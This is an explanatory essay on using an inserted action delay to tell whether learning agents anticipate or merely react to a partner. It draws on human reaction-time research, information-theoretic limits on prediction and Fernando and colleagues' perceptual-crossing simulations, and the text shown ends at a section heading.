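# Action delay and anticipation as a test of whether a learning agent has modelled its partner

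## What is the difference between reacting to a partner and anticipating it?

A listener who hears an invitation and then accepts it is reacting. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) describes a listener who anticipates. The speaker begins "Would you like to come", and the listener supplies "for dinner", having started to talk after only the first sound of "come". The speaker had not yet said what the invitation was for, so the listener must have drawn on something available earlier, perhaps the opening of the sentence, the time of day, or long acquaintance with the speaker.

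Experimenters can create the same situation for artificial agents by adding a known delay between what an agent observes and what it does. They then look for behaviour that fits what the partner is doing but comes too early to be a response to it.

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a program in a simulated world. Its partner is the other agent in the interaction, whether an opponent or a collaborator. An agent's observation is the information it takes in at a given moment, its action is what it does, and its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In Fernando and colleagues' simulation, the agents move along a circular track. Each agent observes four numbers: its position, whether it was touching something a moment ago, its last action and its last reward. It can step left,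 step right or stay put.

The policy that maps observations to actions is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The experimenter chooses what earns reward but doesn't specify how to earn it.

Most reinforcement learning assumes that the agent and environment take turns, each waiting for the other. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "pausable". Because nothing changes while the network computes, the agent always acts on the environment's current state. Outside such simulations, a partner keeps moving while the agent computes.

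The action delay, *d*, is the number of time steps between an observation and the earliest executed action that can depend on it. It sets a reaction limit for every event, which is the earliest moment the agent could respond. Suppose *d* is 2 and the agent observes its partner turning left at step 10. The reaction limit is step 12, so no earlier action can be a response to the turn. If the agent's action at step 10 or 11 fits the turn, it counts as anticipation, however it was produced, even by a lucky guess.

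*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), which deals with several agents learning at once, distinguishes observation delay, where the agent sees the world as it was some steps ago, from action delay in a narrower sense, where a choice takes effect some steps later. The reaction limit depends only on the total delay, so *d* counts both kinds.

### Where delays come from

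In people the delay is biological. *A review of human sensory dynamics* attributes it to the sense organs, conduction along the nerves, processing in the brain, and the muscles. In one experiment it describes, a response appeared in the brain about 100 ms after a visual stimulus, and the finger pressed a button 135 ms after that, for a total of 235 ms. When the stimulus acted on the sense of balance instead, the brain response alone took 200 ms. The muscles account for a good part of the delay. *Intention Prediction for Active Upper-Limb Exoskeletons in Industrial Applications* gives a gap of 30 to 150 ms between electrical activity in a muscle and a measurable contraction.

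The total also depends on the task. *Time-delay estimation in biomechanical stability*, a survey of research on human balance, gives an average delay of about 150 ms. Drivers in a simulator took 560 ms to respond to a gust of wind when the simulator gave no sensation of motion, and 440 ms when it did.

Machines have a similar chain of delays. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) adds up the time to collect and transmit an observation, compute an action, and send and apply that action, then rounds the total up to whole steps. The computing time grows with the size of the network. Anokin and colleagues point out that if each layer takes time τ, a plain network of *N* layers acts on information that is *N*τ old, even when the layers work in parallel on successive inputs.

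Robots controlled by today's large neural networks have reaction times approaching those of humans. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), the neural network takes 97 ms to compute and the local network connection adds 10 to 20 ms. The robot gets a new command every 20 ms, so the delay *d* is about 6 steps. The robot in *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) waits 262 ms between requesting actions and receiving them, which is longer than most people need to press a button when a light comes on.

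Delays of this size matter once something in the scene moves. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated robot arms on handling objects that moved at 10 cm per second. A delay of 100 ms cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, although the object moves only a centimetre in that time. On another task, success fell from 86.5% to 74%. Stale observations explain only part of the loss, because in the standard mode of operation the arm also stops while the network computes, and some tasks need continuous motion.

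The third source of delay is an experimenter who adds it deliberately. Fernando and colleagues gave both of their agents a delay of two steps. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, added one to remove the unfair speed advantage of a program playing a fighting game against people. They put each action the program chooses into a queue of length *d*, so it takes effect exactly *d* steps late.

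Engineers use a similar buffer for wireless links, where an agent choosing an action cannot know how long it will take to arrive. The buffer holds every action until the worst-case delay has passed. Wikman and colleagues object that this is wasteful, because most actions could have gone out sooner. The extra waiting is worthwhile for an experimenter who needs to know the reaction limit exactly.

### How fast people react

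Firoiu and colleagues assumed that people take 250 ms on average to react to something they see, which is 15 frames in their game, running at 60 frames per second. They considered 12 frames, or 200 ms, the shortest plausible reaction time for a human player. A program with no added delay can respond within one frame, or about 17 ms.

Laboratory measurements agree reasonably well with that range. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 ms, or 213 ms once they subtracted the lag of the monitor and mouse. They estimated that detecting the stimulus took about 131 ms. Other large studies report averages from 233 ms to nearly 400 ms. Woods and colleagues suspect that differences in equipment cause much of this spread,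 since ordinary computers can add up to 100 ms.

People react faster to sounds than to things they see. Among the 120 students in *Assessment of Learning Styles and Reaction Times Among Health Care Students*, reaction times averaged 200 ms for visual cues and 152 ms, or about 9 frames, for auditory ones. A cutoff based on visual reaction times would therefore misclassify some quick reactions to sound as anticipation.

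To count as anticipation, an action has to come sooner than the fastest possible reaction, not just sooner than the average one. The reaction times of the people Woods and colleagues tested varied from trial to trial, with a typical standard deviation of 40 ms for each person. A button press at 150 ms could therefore be an unusually quick reaction or a lucky guess. The experimenters excluded every press under 110 ms as a false alarm, and still thought that some of the remaining presses were probably guesses.

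Athletics has used a crude test of this kind for years. Under Scottish Athletics' *Key Rules and Regulations* (2026), the timing system signals a possible false start when a sprinter's reaction time is below 100 ms. According to The Independent's *What are the false start rules at World Athletics Championships?*, this limit is based on the idea that nobody can react faster, so a quicker start means the athlete anticipated the gun. The rules also set no fixed interval between "Set" and the shot, which makes the gun hard to predict.

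The 100 ms threshold is less well supported than its use suggests. *Sprint Start Regulation in Athletics* (2021), a research review, reports criticism that the threshold lacks scientific support. It also notes that sprinters push with their arms before their feet, while the sensors are in the foot blocks. In *On the apparent decrease in Olympic sprinter reaction times*, Mirshams Shahshahani, Lipps and colleagues (2018) found that recorded reaction times fell between the 2004 and 2016 Games without a matching improvement in race times. They attribute this to the timing company lowering the force a sprinter must exert before the blocks register a start. A measured human reaction limit therefore depends partly on the apparatus, whereas in a simulation with an inserted delay, the experimenter sets the limit as a number of steps.

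### Anticipating what?

A reaction limit is always measured from a particular event, so the same act can come too early to be a reaction to one event but late enough to be a reaction to another. The listener who says "for dinner" is anticipating those words and reacting to "Would you like to". *On Learning to Anticipate in Youth Sport* treats anticipation as the use of information that arises before the event in question. In tennis, for example, a player returning a serve can anticipate the ball by reacting to the server's movements before the ball is in flight.

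People both react and anticipate in ordinary conversation, so neither label means much until we specify the event being reacted to or anticipated. Torreira, Bögels and Levinson (2015) note in *Breathing for answering* that the average gap between one speaker and the next is between 0 and 300 ms, yet preparing even a simple sentence can take 1,500 ms. People must therefore begin working out their answers before the question ends. This leaves open whether they also predict when it will end.

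One study tested whether people predict when a question will end by recording the breathing of Dutch friends in conversation. Someone who had predicted the end would breathe in well before it, to be ready to speak. Instead, the breath most often came about 15 ms after the question ended. Since a breath takes at least 140 ms to start, the trigger was probably something in the last syllables of the question. On this account, people anticipate the content of a question but react to its ending.

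### Acting early, having a model, understanding

Someone who finishes another person's sentence has acted early. The claims that she has a model of the speaker and that she understands the speaker are separate, and evidence from timing supports the three claims to very different degrees.

With a trustworthy reaction limit and a record of who did what when, we can tell whether an agent acted too early to be reacting. This alone doesn't show that it predicted its partner. A sprinter who leaves the blocks 80 ms after the gun has, if the limit is right, moved too early to be reacting to it, but if the starter is unpredictable, the sprinter most likely guessed. A long run of early actions that fit the partner better than chance would allow is more informative, because the agent's behaviour must then reflect something predictable about the partner.

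An agent can anticipate its partner without having a model of that partner. An internal model is a state or process inside an agent that carries information about how something outside the agent behaves, and that the agent uses to predict that behaviour. A partner model is an internal model of one particular partner. A listener who hears an invitation around six in the evening can guess from a general knowledge of invitations that it will end with "for dinner", whoever is speaking. The program built by Firoiu and colleagues contains an explicit predictive model, a network that estimates what state the game will be in when a delayed action takes effect, but this model treats the opponent as part of the environment and doesn't represent it separately.

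Response speed is a poor guide to whether someone has learned to anticipate a particular partner. *Anticipation training for expert tennis players when facing a specific player* compared players who practised against a single opponent, players who practised against various opponents, and a control group. The average response time fell from 669 to 495 ms, with no reliable difference between the groups, but only the players who had practised against the single opponent became more accurate at anticipating that opponent. This improvement in accuracy points to knowledge of a particular person, and response times alone would not have revealed it.

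Even that kind of specificity does not settle whether an agent has modelled its partner. Fernando and colleagues do not expect the policies their agents learned to work with a new partner. The policies could fail either because each agent had a model of its original partner or because each had settled into a fixed routine that happened to suit the other's.

Understanding a partner takes more than anticipating it. Someone may know exactly when a neighbour leaves the house each morning without knowing where the neighbour goes or why. Fernando and colleagues describe correct expectations about what a person will do next as only "one sense" in which one can be said to understand that person, and they credit the policy with anticipation only in "an implicit sense". They also consider what the speaker gains. When the listener finishes the speaker's sentence, she shows him that she knew what was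 coming. If he finds this rewarding, he has a reason to make himself easier to anticipate, and the easier he is to anticipate, the less she needs to know about him to do it correctly.

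## Why does a delay separate anticipation from reaction?

With an action delay of two steps, an agent cannot respond to either of its partner's last two moves. Fernando and colleagues argue that if its actions still fit those moves, its policy must have anticipated them. Spelling out this one-sentence argument shows which assumptions it depends on, and also yields a limit on how well any agent could do against a given partner.

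### What the agent has to go on

Let A be the action an agent executes at step *t*, and M the move its partner makes at the same step. If the delay is *d*, the agent chose A using nothing later than its observation at step *t* − *d*. The partner has moved *d* times since then, and M is the most recent of those moves. Let H be the history, meaning all the information the agent had when it chose A.

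The history includes the agent's pending actions, which it has chosen but which have not yet taken effect. In Fernando and colleagues' simulation, each step moves an agent a twentieth of the way around the circle. If an agent has two steps to the right pending, it will be a tenth of the circle away from where it last observed itself by the time its next choice takes effect. Whether it then touches its partner depends on those two steps as well as on the partner.

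Lee, Kim and Han (2026) describe this situation for a single agent in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*. They define an augmented state as the last state the agent observed together with the *d* actions it has chosen since. Running the rules of the world forward from that last state, one step for each pending action, gives a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in now. The number of augmented states grows quickly with the delay. With three possible actions, each last observed state has 9 augmented states when the delay is two steps and 243 when it is five. Many of them lead to the same belief, and Lee and colleagues merge those because an agent gains nothing by telling them apart.

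They assume that each observation shows the complete state of the world. An agent rarely sees everything that determines what its partner will do, so it may need to use earlier observations as well as the last one.

The delay doesn't have to be constant. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, consider sensors whose readings can arrive out of order, so the reading from step 8 may arrive before the one from step 7. H is then whatever has arrived by the time the agent chooses. As they put it, "no policy can exploit observations that have not yet arrived". An experimenter can still run a delay test, but needs a record of what had arrived before each choice.

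Once we fix the history H, the agent's choice A is independent of the partner's move M. For a given history, the agent either always makes the same choice or chooses at random with fixed probabilities, and the partner's later move affects neither. This holds only if no information about the partner reaches the agent by a faster route, no outside event missing from H influences both of them, and the partner cannot see A before making its own move. Under those conditions, if A and M match more often than chance would allow, something in H must have made M predictable, and the agent's choice must have depended on it.

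### The ceiling on anticipation

We can quantify the same reasoning with the mutual information between A and M, written I(A; M). This is the uncertainty about M minus the uncertainty that remains once we know A. When M has two possible values, one with probability *p*, the uncertainty about M is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is 1 bit when the two values are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain.

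We can count the information that H and A together carry about M in two ways, depending on which we learn first:

I(H, A; M) = I(H; M) + I(A; M | H)

I(H, A; M) = I(A; M) + I(H; M | A)

The vertical bar means "given". In the first line, I(A; M | H) is zero, because A is independent of M once we know H. In the second line, I(H; M | A) cannot be negative. Therefore:

I(A; M) ≤ I(H; M)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves in much the same way in *Information and Coding Theory*. Processing data cannot add information about their source. Here the policy processes the history, so a larger network or longer training may bring I(A; M) closer to the ceiling but not above it.

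Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013) make the equivalent point about brains in *Predictive information in a sensory population*. How many bits the past provides about the future depends on the structure of the world, not on what the brain computes. When a partner responds to the agent, the agent's own behaviour is part of that structure, so the agent could raise the limit on how much it can predict by drawing its partner into a routine.

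Palmer and colleagues also measured how close living cells come to such a limit. They showed a salamander's retina a dark bar whose path was partly predictable, because the bar had some inertia but also received random kicks. The cells' activity carried the most information about where the bar had been roughly 80 ms earlier, but also some about where it would go next. One group of five cells captured 0.11 bits about the past. That would allow at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the cells achieved 98% of this maximum, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points.

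### A partner that tends to repeat itself

Suppose the partner goes left or right at each step, repeating its previous move with probability 0.9. The agent tries to make the same move at the same time. When *d* is 1, the agent has seen the partner's previous move, so it can match the partner 90% of the time by copying that move.

With a longer delay, copying the last move seen works if the partner has since switched an even number of times, because every two switches return it to the same move. At *d* = 2, the chance of no switches is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the chance of two is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so copying works with probability 0.82.

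EPFL's *Solutions to Homework 8* (2022) derives the general formula using a bit that passes through a chain of noisy channels. If the bit switches with probability *p* at each step, the chances of an even and an odd number of switches after *d* steps add up to 1. The even chance minus the odd chance is (1 − 2*p*)ᵈ, since each step contributes a factor of (1 − *p*) − *p*. Adding the two equations and halving gives the chance of an even number of switches, which is (1 + 0.8ᵈ)/2 when *p* = 0.1.

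| Delay *d* (steps) | Best possible match rate | Ceiling on mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.01 bits |

No other rule can improve on these figures. The partner's next move depends only on its current one, so moves before the last one seen add no information. At every delay, the last move seen is still the more likely one, so copying it is the agent's best choice. The last move seen is therefore what Tulsiani calls a sufficient statistic, a summary that preserves all the relevant information.

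The best way to anticipate this partner therefore looks exactly like slow imitation. The agent repeats the partner's move from *d* steps earlier, which usually works because the partner usually hasn't changed direction. This still counts as anticipation because each action comes before the reaction limit for the move it matches.

This example also shows how an action can be independent of a move and still match it so often. When *d* = 2, the agent goes left at every step at which the last move seen was left. The partner goes left at 82% of these steps and right at the rest. Because the agent's action is the same at all of them, knowing it doesn't help us tell which way the partner went. The action and the move are related only when we also include the steps at which the last move seen was right.

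Mutual information measures dependence, not agreement. An agent that always did the opposite of the last move it saw would also reach 0.32 bits at *d* = 2, but it would match its partner only 18% of the time.

The ceiling falls quickly as the delay grows. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results on how much information must be lost at each noisy step. If a step flips a bit with probability *p*, at most (1 − 2*p*)² of the information survives, which is 64% for this partner. After ten steps almost none is left. At a ten-step delay, the best possible agent gains only 5 percentage points over the 50% match rate expected from random guessing. Over 50 steps, a random guesser's match rate would typically stray from 50% by more than that, about 7 points. A longer delay rules out slower reactions, but it also leaves less anticipation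 to detect.

### A partner that follows a cycle

Delay harms performance in this way only if the world is partly random. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much reward an agent loses because the world changes while it computes. Its worst-case bound on the loss from a delay of *d* steps grows with 1 − *q*ᵈ, where *q* is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. For the partner that tends to repeat itself, *q* is 0.9, and *q*ᵈ is the chance that it doesn't switch at all during the delay. If nothing is random, *q* is 1 and delay causes no loss.

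If a partner repeats the cycle left, left, right, an agent that knows the partner's place in the cycle can predict every future move and match it at any delay. When *d* is 2, an agent that copies the last move it saw goes left when the partner goes right, left when the partner goes left, and right when the partner goes left, so it matches only one time in three. An agent that ignored the partner and always went left would match two times in three.

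A table keyed on the partner's last two observed moves always gives the correct action. If those moves were left and then left, the partner will next go right and then left. The agent needs to match the second of these upcoming moves, so it should go left. It should also go left after seeing left and then right, but go right after seeing right and then left.

The history contained everything the agent needed, but copying discarded the relevant part. Palmer and colleagues give an example using a moving bar. Two records each hold 0.42 bits about the bar's past, but the one that is more precise about position provides 0.40 bits about its future, while the one that is more precise about velocity provides only 0.18.

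Mutual information and match rate rank the simple strategies in opposite orders. An agent that always goes left matches its partner twice as often as one that copies, but its actions carry no information about the partner's because they never vary. The copying agent's actions carry log₂ 3 − 4/3, or about 0.25 bits, compared with 0.92 bits for the table. Tulsiani uses the same joint probabilities as an example. An agent that always goes left may well have learned in training that its partner goes left more often, but mutual information measured during the test would not show this.

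There is no exact conversion between the two measures either. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, gives a minimum error rate for the uncertainty left after an observation. For the partner that tends to repeat itself, with *d* = 2, the remaining uncertainty is 0.68 bits and the minimum error rate is 18%, which copying achieves exactly. For the cyclic partner, an agent that remembers only the last move seen has about the same uncertainty left, 0.67 bits. The minimum from the inequality is 17%, but no rule based on that one move has an error rate below 33%. Experimenters should therefore report both measures.

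Increasing *d* from 2 to 3 makes copying perfect, because the partner's cycle is three steps long and the agent copies the move the partner is about to repeat. A poor strategy can therefore look excellent at a single delay, which is a good reason to test several.

People have long played against tables of this kind. In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Neither can react to the other's current choice, so the game has a built-in delay of one step. Shannon's 1953 machine, built from relays at Bell Labs, played this game using an eight-state model of its human opponent. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* recreates a later version that predicts from the last two rounds.

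*Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a similar program that looks back over at most three of the player's choices, a limit intended to reflect human memory. It might record that a player usually chooses 1 after two 0s. A table of such patterns can anticipate the player's choices, but whether it understands the player is a separate question.

### A partner that chooses at random

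If the partner tosses a fair coin at every step, H carries no information about M and the ceiling is zero. Every strategy matches half the time in the long run, at any delay, so an experiment with such a partner cannot reveal an agent's ability to anticipate.

Many experiments with people have had this problem. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (2021) notes that most studies of the game used either a computer that chose at random or human opponents who changed from round to round. Participants had no stable pattern to discover, so the results could not show whether they were able to outwit a particular opponent.

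The experimenter has to check the order of the partner's moves as well as their frequencies. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each move a third of the time, as a random player would, but every move can be predicted from the one before.

People are bad at acting randomly, even when they try. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes the common belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Someone who makes up a sequence of tosses with this belief will switch too often, which an opponent can exploit. *Challenging local realism with human choices* reports that people show fewer such biases in a competitive game that rewards unpredictability. Telling a human partner to act randomly therefore can't be relied on to bring the ceiling down to zero.

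### How to interpret a result

If the assumptions hold, a positive result proves that the agent exploited something predictable about its partner, but not what the regularity was or how the policy used it. It also doesn't prove that the agent learned anything, since a programmer could write the copying rule in one line, and that rule would be optimal against the partner that tends to repeat itself. To find out more, the experimenter can change the partner or the delay. At *d* = 2, an agent that copies and one that uses a table perform differently against the cyclic partner, whereas at *d* = 3 both are perfect.

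A null result is harder to interpret. The partner may have had no regularity to exploit, or it may have had one that the agent didn't learn. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* gives an example of the second case. People played 300 rounds against the same opponent, and their moves depended in complex ways on what had happened earlier, but their opponents failed to exploit this.

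An agent can also fail to find a pattern that it could easily use. In *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on a large language model play rock, paper, scissors against programmed opponents. The agent formed hypotheses about each opponent's strategy and tested them. Like the people who had played the same opponents, it exploited simple patterns, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled with more complex ones. When Cross and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the strategies, its win rate rose above 80% against six of the seven opponents. They conclude that its main difficulty was coming up with the right hypothesis, not acting on it.

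An experimenter who wrote the partner's program can calculate the ceiling before the test, so a null result against a partner known to be predictable suggests that the agent is at fault. With a human partner or another learning agent, the experimenter has to estimate the ceiling from recorded moves, which takes a lot of data. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* considers how well one can predict the eighth entry in a made-up sequence of coin tosses from the first seven. There are 128 possible seven-toss histories, so even its 21,975 sequences, from 167 people, average only about 170 examples of each. Every extra toss in the history would halve that number. If a prediction method succeeds on fresh data, the ceiling is above zero, but failure doesn't show that the ceiling is zero, because the method may have missed a pattern in the partner's moves.

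## What happened when learning agents were given a delay and rewarded for mutual influence?

Fernando and colleagues applied their two-step delay to a pair of agents that were both still learning. Each partner's predictability depended on what the two learned together, so nobody could calculate it in advance. The task, perceptual crossing, came from experiments with people. The human results are a reason for caution, because two players can keep finding each other even when neither can recognise the other.

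### Two people on a line

*Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (Auvray, Lenay and Stewart, 2009) reports an experiment on how little information people need to tell another person from an object. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. In each of ten pairs, the blindfolded partners sat in separate rooms. Each used a mouse to move a cursor along an invisible 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the cursor met something, small pins pressed against a finger of the participant's other hand.

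Participants could meet their partner's cursor, a fixed object that only one of them could feel, or a decoy that stayed 50 pixels from the partner's cursor and copied its every movement. Both people felt the contact when their cursors met, but when someone touched the decoy, the partner felt nothing. The experimenters asked participants to click when they thought they had met their partner, but didn't explain how the decoy moved.

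| What the participant touched | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Decoy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were correct, yet a touch from the decoy was at least as likely to prompt a click as a touch from the partner. The clicks were mostly right because people met their partner more than three times as often as the decoy, so the pair solved a problem that neither person could solve alone. Lenay and Stewart attribute the more frequent meetings to people's tendency to turn back when they feel something, to feel it again. When the two cursors meet, both people turn back, so they keep meeting. When a cursor meets a decoy, the partner feels nothing and moves on, taking the decoy along.

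Critics concluded that the clicks showed very little about what the participants knew. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) summarise the objection in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, saying that a mouse that clicked automatically at regular intervals would have done about as well. Lenay and Stewart tried giving each object its own sound and asking people afterwards which sound was their partner's. Participants identified all three objects correctly in 60 of 80 sessions, but Froese and colleagues point out that participants could have done this by noticing which moving object they met more often.

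In their own experiment, Froese and colleagues asked 17 pairs to cooperate and allowed each person one click per one-minute trial. The median accuracy was 92%. This time people did distinguish the partner from the decoy. The chance of a click after each contact was 1.17% for the partner, 0.65% for the decoy and 0.20% for the fixed object. Pairs who both clicked correctly had also taken turns more, one moving while the other kept still. Kojima, Froese and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the recordings in *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* and found that people became aware of their partner after a period of being touched, and then switched to doing the touching. Fernando and colleagues' reward depends on a similar alternation.

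### The simulated version

In the simulation, the loop has length 1 and each move covers 0.05, so a lap takes 20 moves. The decoy, which Fernando and colleagues call a shadow, is 0.2, or four moves, away from its owner. Each agent also has a fixed object that only that agent can feel. An episode lasts 100 steps, enough for at most five laps.

Both policies are recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next, so an agent can use touches from well before its latest observation and could even count the steps. The two policies learn at the same time using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes a policy.

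Earlier simulations of perceptual crossing used artificial evolution, selecting agents that stayed close to their partners. Fernando and colleagues object that this assumes an oracle that can already identify which object is the other agent. They wanted a motive that would lead agents to each other without one, so they calculated each agent's reward only from what that agent felt and did. This also helps the delay test, because the agents observe their last reward, and a reward based on the partner's position would have told them about the partner even when they weren't touching it.

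Fernando and colleagues first tried a curiosity reward, as a control. A separate network predicts, with confidence *p*, whether the agent will touch something at the next step. The agent earns 1 − *p* if the prediction is right and *pⁿ* if it is wrong, so it earns most when a confident prediction fails. Agents trained this way preferred each other only briefly, around 200 iterations into training. They suggest that any predictor handles some situations badly, and that a policy can find these situations among inanimate objects as easily as with a partner.

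An imitation reward worked better. It compares the first five steps of a ten-step history with the last five. An agent earns reward if it stands still while its touch signal changes in some pattern, then reproduces that pattern by moving. It also earns reward if it produces a pattern by moving, then stands still and feels the same pattern come back. Agents trained with this reward touched each other far more than they touched anything else, and their exchanges were very stereotyped.

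### A reward for influencing and being influenced

The delay condition uses a looser form of the imitation reward, in which what happens second only has to depend on what happened first, not copy it. The calculation divides an agent's recent history into chunks of four steps.

In one type of chunk, the agent stands still during steps 1 and 2, so any change in its touch signal comes from something else moving. It then moves during step 3 or 4 and causes another change. If the later changes depend on the earlier ones, this counts as impressionability, because the agent seems to have responded to its partner. In the other type of chunk, the agent moves first and stands still during steps 3 and 4. The same dependence then counts as influence, because the partner seems to have responded to the agent.

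For each type, Fernando and colleagues calculate the mutual information between the two halves over the last 20 chunks. They add pseudo-counts (a few imaginary cases in every cell of the frequency table) so that a handful of coincidences can't produce a large value. They then repeat the calculation for only the first 15 of those chunks and subtract that result from the first. The agent's reward is the sum of the differences for impressionability and influence.

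Because of the subtraction, agents are rewarded for increasing the mutual information, not for keeping it high. Suppose that a touch begins and ends equally often in the first half of a chunk, that this fully determines what happens in the second half, and that each of the table's four cells gets one pseudo-count. The true mutual information is 1 bit, but the estimate is 0.586 bits from 20 chunks and 0.513 bits from 15 (split eight to seven). The reward is the difference, which is only 0.073 even though the relationship is perfect, so total reward is a poor guide to how closely a pair is coordinated.

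With the mutual-influence reward and no delay, the agents again touched each other more than they touched the fixed object or the decoy, and their patterns were less rigid than with the imitation reward. Touching the fixed object earned them nothing, because it cannot cause a change while the agent stands still, and touching the decoy earned them little. More contact didn't always mean more reward. In the training run that Fernando and colleagues show, contact between the agents had fallen by iteration 1,500 while reward was still rising.

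Unexpectedly, removing the impressionability term did not change how often the agents met. The agents took turns influencing each other. Whenever one was close enough to influence its partner, the partner was also close enough to influence it.

### When only one agent has something to gain

Impressionability did matter in a task that rewarded only one of the agents. At the start of each episode, the first agent receives a random signal of +1 or −1. If the signal is +1, it gains a point for every step its partner spends in the top half of the loop and loses a point for every step in the bottom half. A signal of −1 reverses these rewards. The first agent can score anywhere from −100 to 100 points per episode on this task, and would average about zero if its partner wandered at random.

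Without the mutual-information reward, the partner didn't cooperate. When both agents also received that reward, the first agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half by interacting with it. The partner found contact rewarding, so the first agent could use it as an incentive. Across five runs, removing impressionability reduced the time the agents spent together and made it harder for the first agent to get its partner to the right place.

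The first agent had an unusual advantage because its last reward showed which half its partner was in, even when they weren't touching. Fernando and colleagues don't say they used the two-step delay in this task. The result also doesn't require anticipation, because the first agent could have guided a partner that simply reacted to each touch.

### Adding the delay

Fernando and colleagues kept the reward for influence and impressionability and gave both agents the two-step delay. They ran each reward setting five times. The agents still strongly preferred each other to the decoy and the fixed object. They earned less reward than agents without a delay but touched each other more often.

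The agents learned to travel round the loop together, occasionally stopping and then catching up. People do something similar. One participant in *Dancing together in virtual space*, a study using the human version of the task, described having "stuck to her heels".

The reward covers four steps, so some rewarded responses could be reactions even with the delay. We have to follow a touch through the simulation to see which ones.

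Each observation shows whether the agent was touching something at the previous step. A change in touch at step 1 of a chunk therefore reaches the agent at step 2, and with the two-step delay, the agent can first act on it at step 4. A change at step 2 reaches the agent at step 3, too late to act on before step 5, when the chunk is over. If the two-step delay is instead counted from the touch itself, each response can come one step sooner.

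| When the touch changes | Earliest response without delay | Earliest response with delay counted from the observation | Earliest response with delay counted from the touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 3 |
| Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 4 |

The reward links changes at steps 1 and 2 to what happens at steps 3 and 4, which makes four possible pairs. Without a delay, all four could be reactions. The description of the simulation suggests that the delay is counted from the observation, in which case an action at step 4 could still be a reaction to a change at step 1. If the delay is counted from the touch, three of the four pairs could be reactions.

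The agents may therefore have been partly reactive. An agent could earn reward by responding at step 4 to what it felt at step 1, without anticipating anything. It would miss the opportunities that depended on a change at step 2, so it would earn less than an agent without a delay. Fernando and colleagues did find that agents with a delay earned less. That drop in reward is also consistent with anticipation, because a longer delay makes a partner harder to predict.

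### Mutual information without reaction or anticipation

The reward has another weakness, which no delay would fix. A touch has to end before another can begin, so if the last change in the first half of a chunk was the beginning of a touch, the next change must be an ending, and vice versa. When each half contains one change, the first determines the second. If beginnings and endings are equally common in the first half, this alone provides one bit of mutual information.

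This applies if the calculation records whether each change was a start or a stop. Fernando and colleagues record this for the imitation reward, and their account of the mutual-information reward also refers to changes of this kind. An agent that repeatedly stood still for two steps and then moved for two, on a fixed schedule, could then produce mutual information while ignoring its touch signal, as long as its partner moved at suitable times.

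The problem comes from measuring touches, which depend on both agents' positions. The delay test depends on whether an agent's own action fits a partner's move that the agent could not yet have used. Applying it here would require comparing the agents' moves directly, at intervals shorter than the reaction limit. Fernando and colleagues report no such comparison, so high reward under delay doesn't establish that either agent anticipated the other.

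### Travelling together

Their description of the agents' movements is more suggestive of anticipation. If an agent stays in contact with a moving partner for several steps, its moves must fit the partner's as they happen, which counts as anticipation. The reward didn't directly encourage sustained contact, because it depends on changes in touch. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that their reward cannot capture the significance of such contact, although an agent could infer from it that its partner was moving too.

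Very simple policies can do the same. Two agents that always move right will stay together for the rest of the episode once they meet, even though their unvarying moves carry no information about each other. The stops are more informative, because an agent that always moves right can't match them.

Suppose two agents are travelling together and one stops. If one move is enough to break contact, the other loses contact as soon as it moves ahead. It learns of the loss a step later and can't act on it for another two, by which time it has gone three moves too far, or 0.15 of the way round the loop. An agent that anticipated the stop would halt at the same time as its partner.

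The recorded movements could distinguish these cases, but Fernando and colleagues mention only that the agents occasionally stopped and caught up. Having to catch up suggests that agents sometimes failed to anticipate when their partner would stop or start again. But the reward could equally explain this behaviour, since an agent can earn nothing unless it stands still for two steps and its touch signal changes. An agent that periodically stopped, let its partner move away, and then caught up would meet both requirements.

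### Why delay might increase contact

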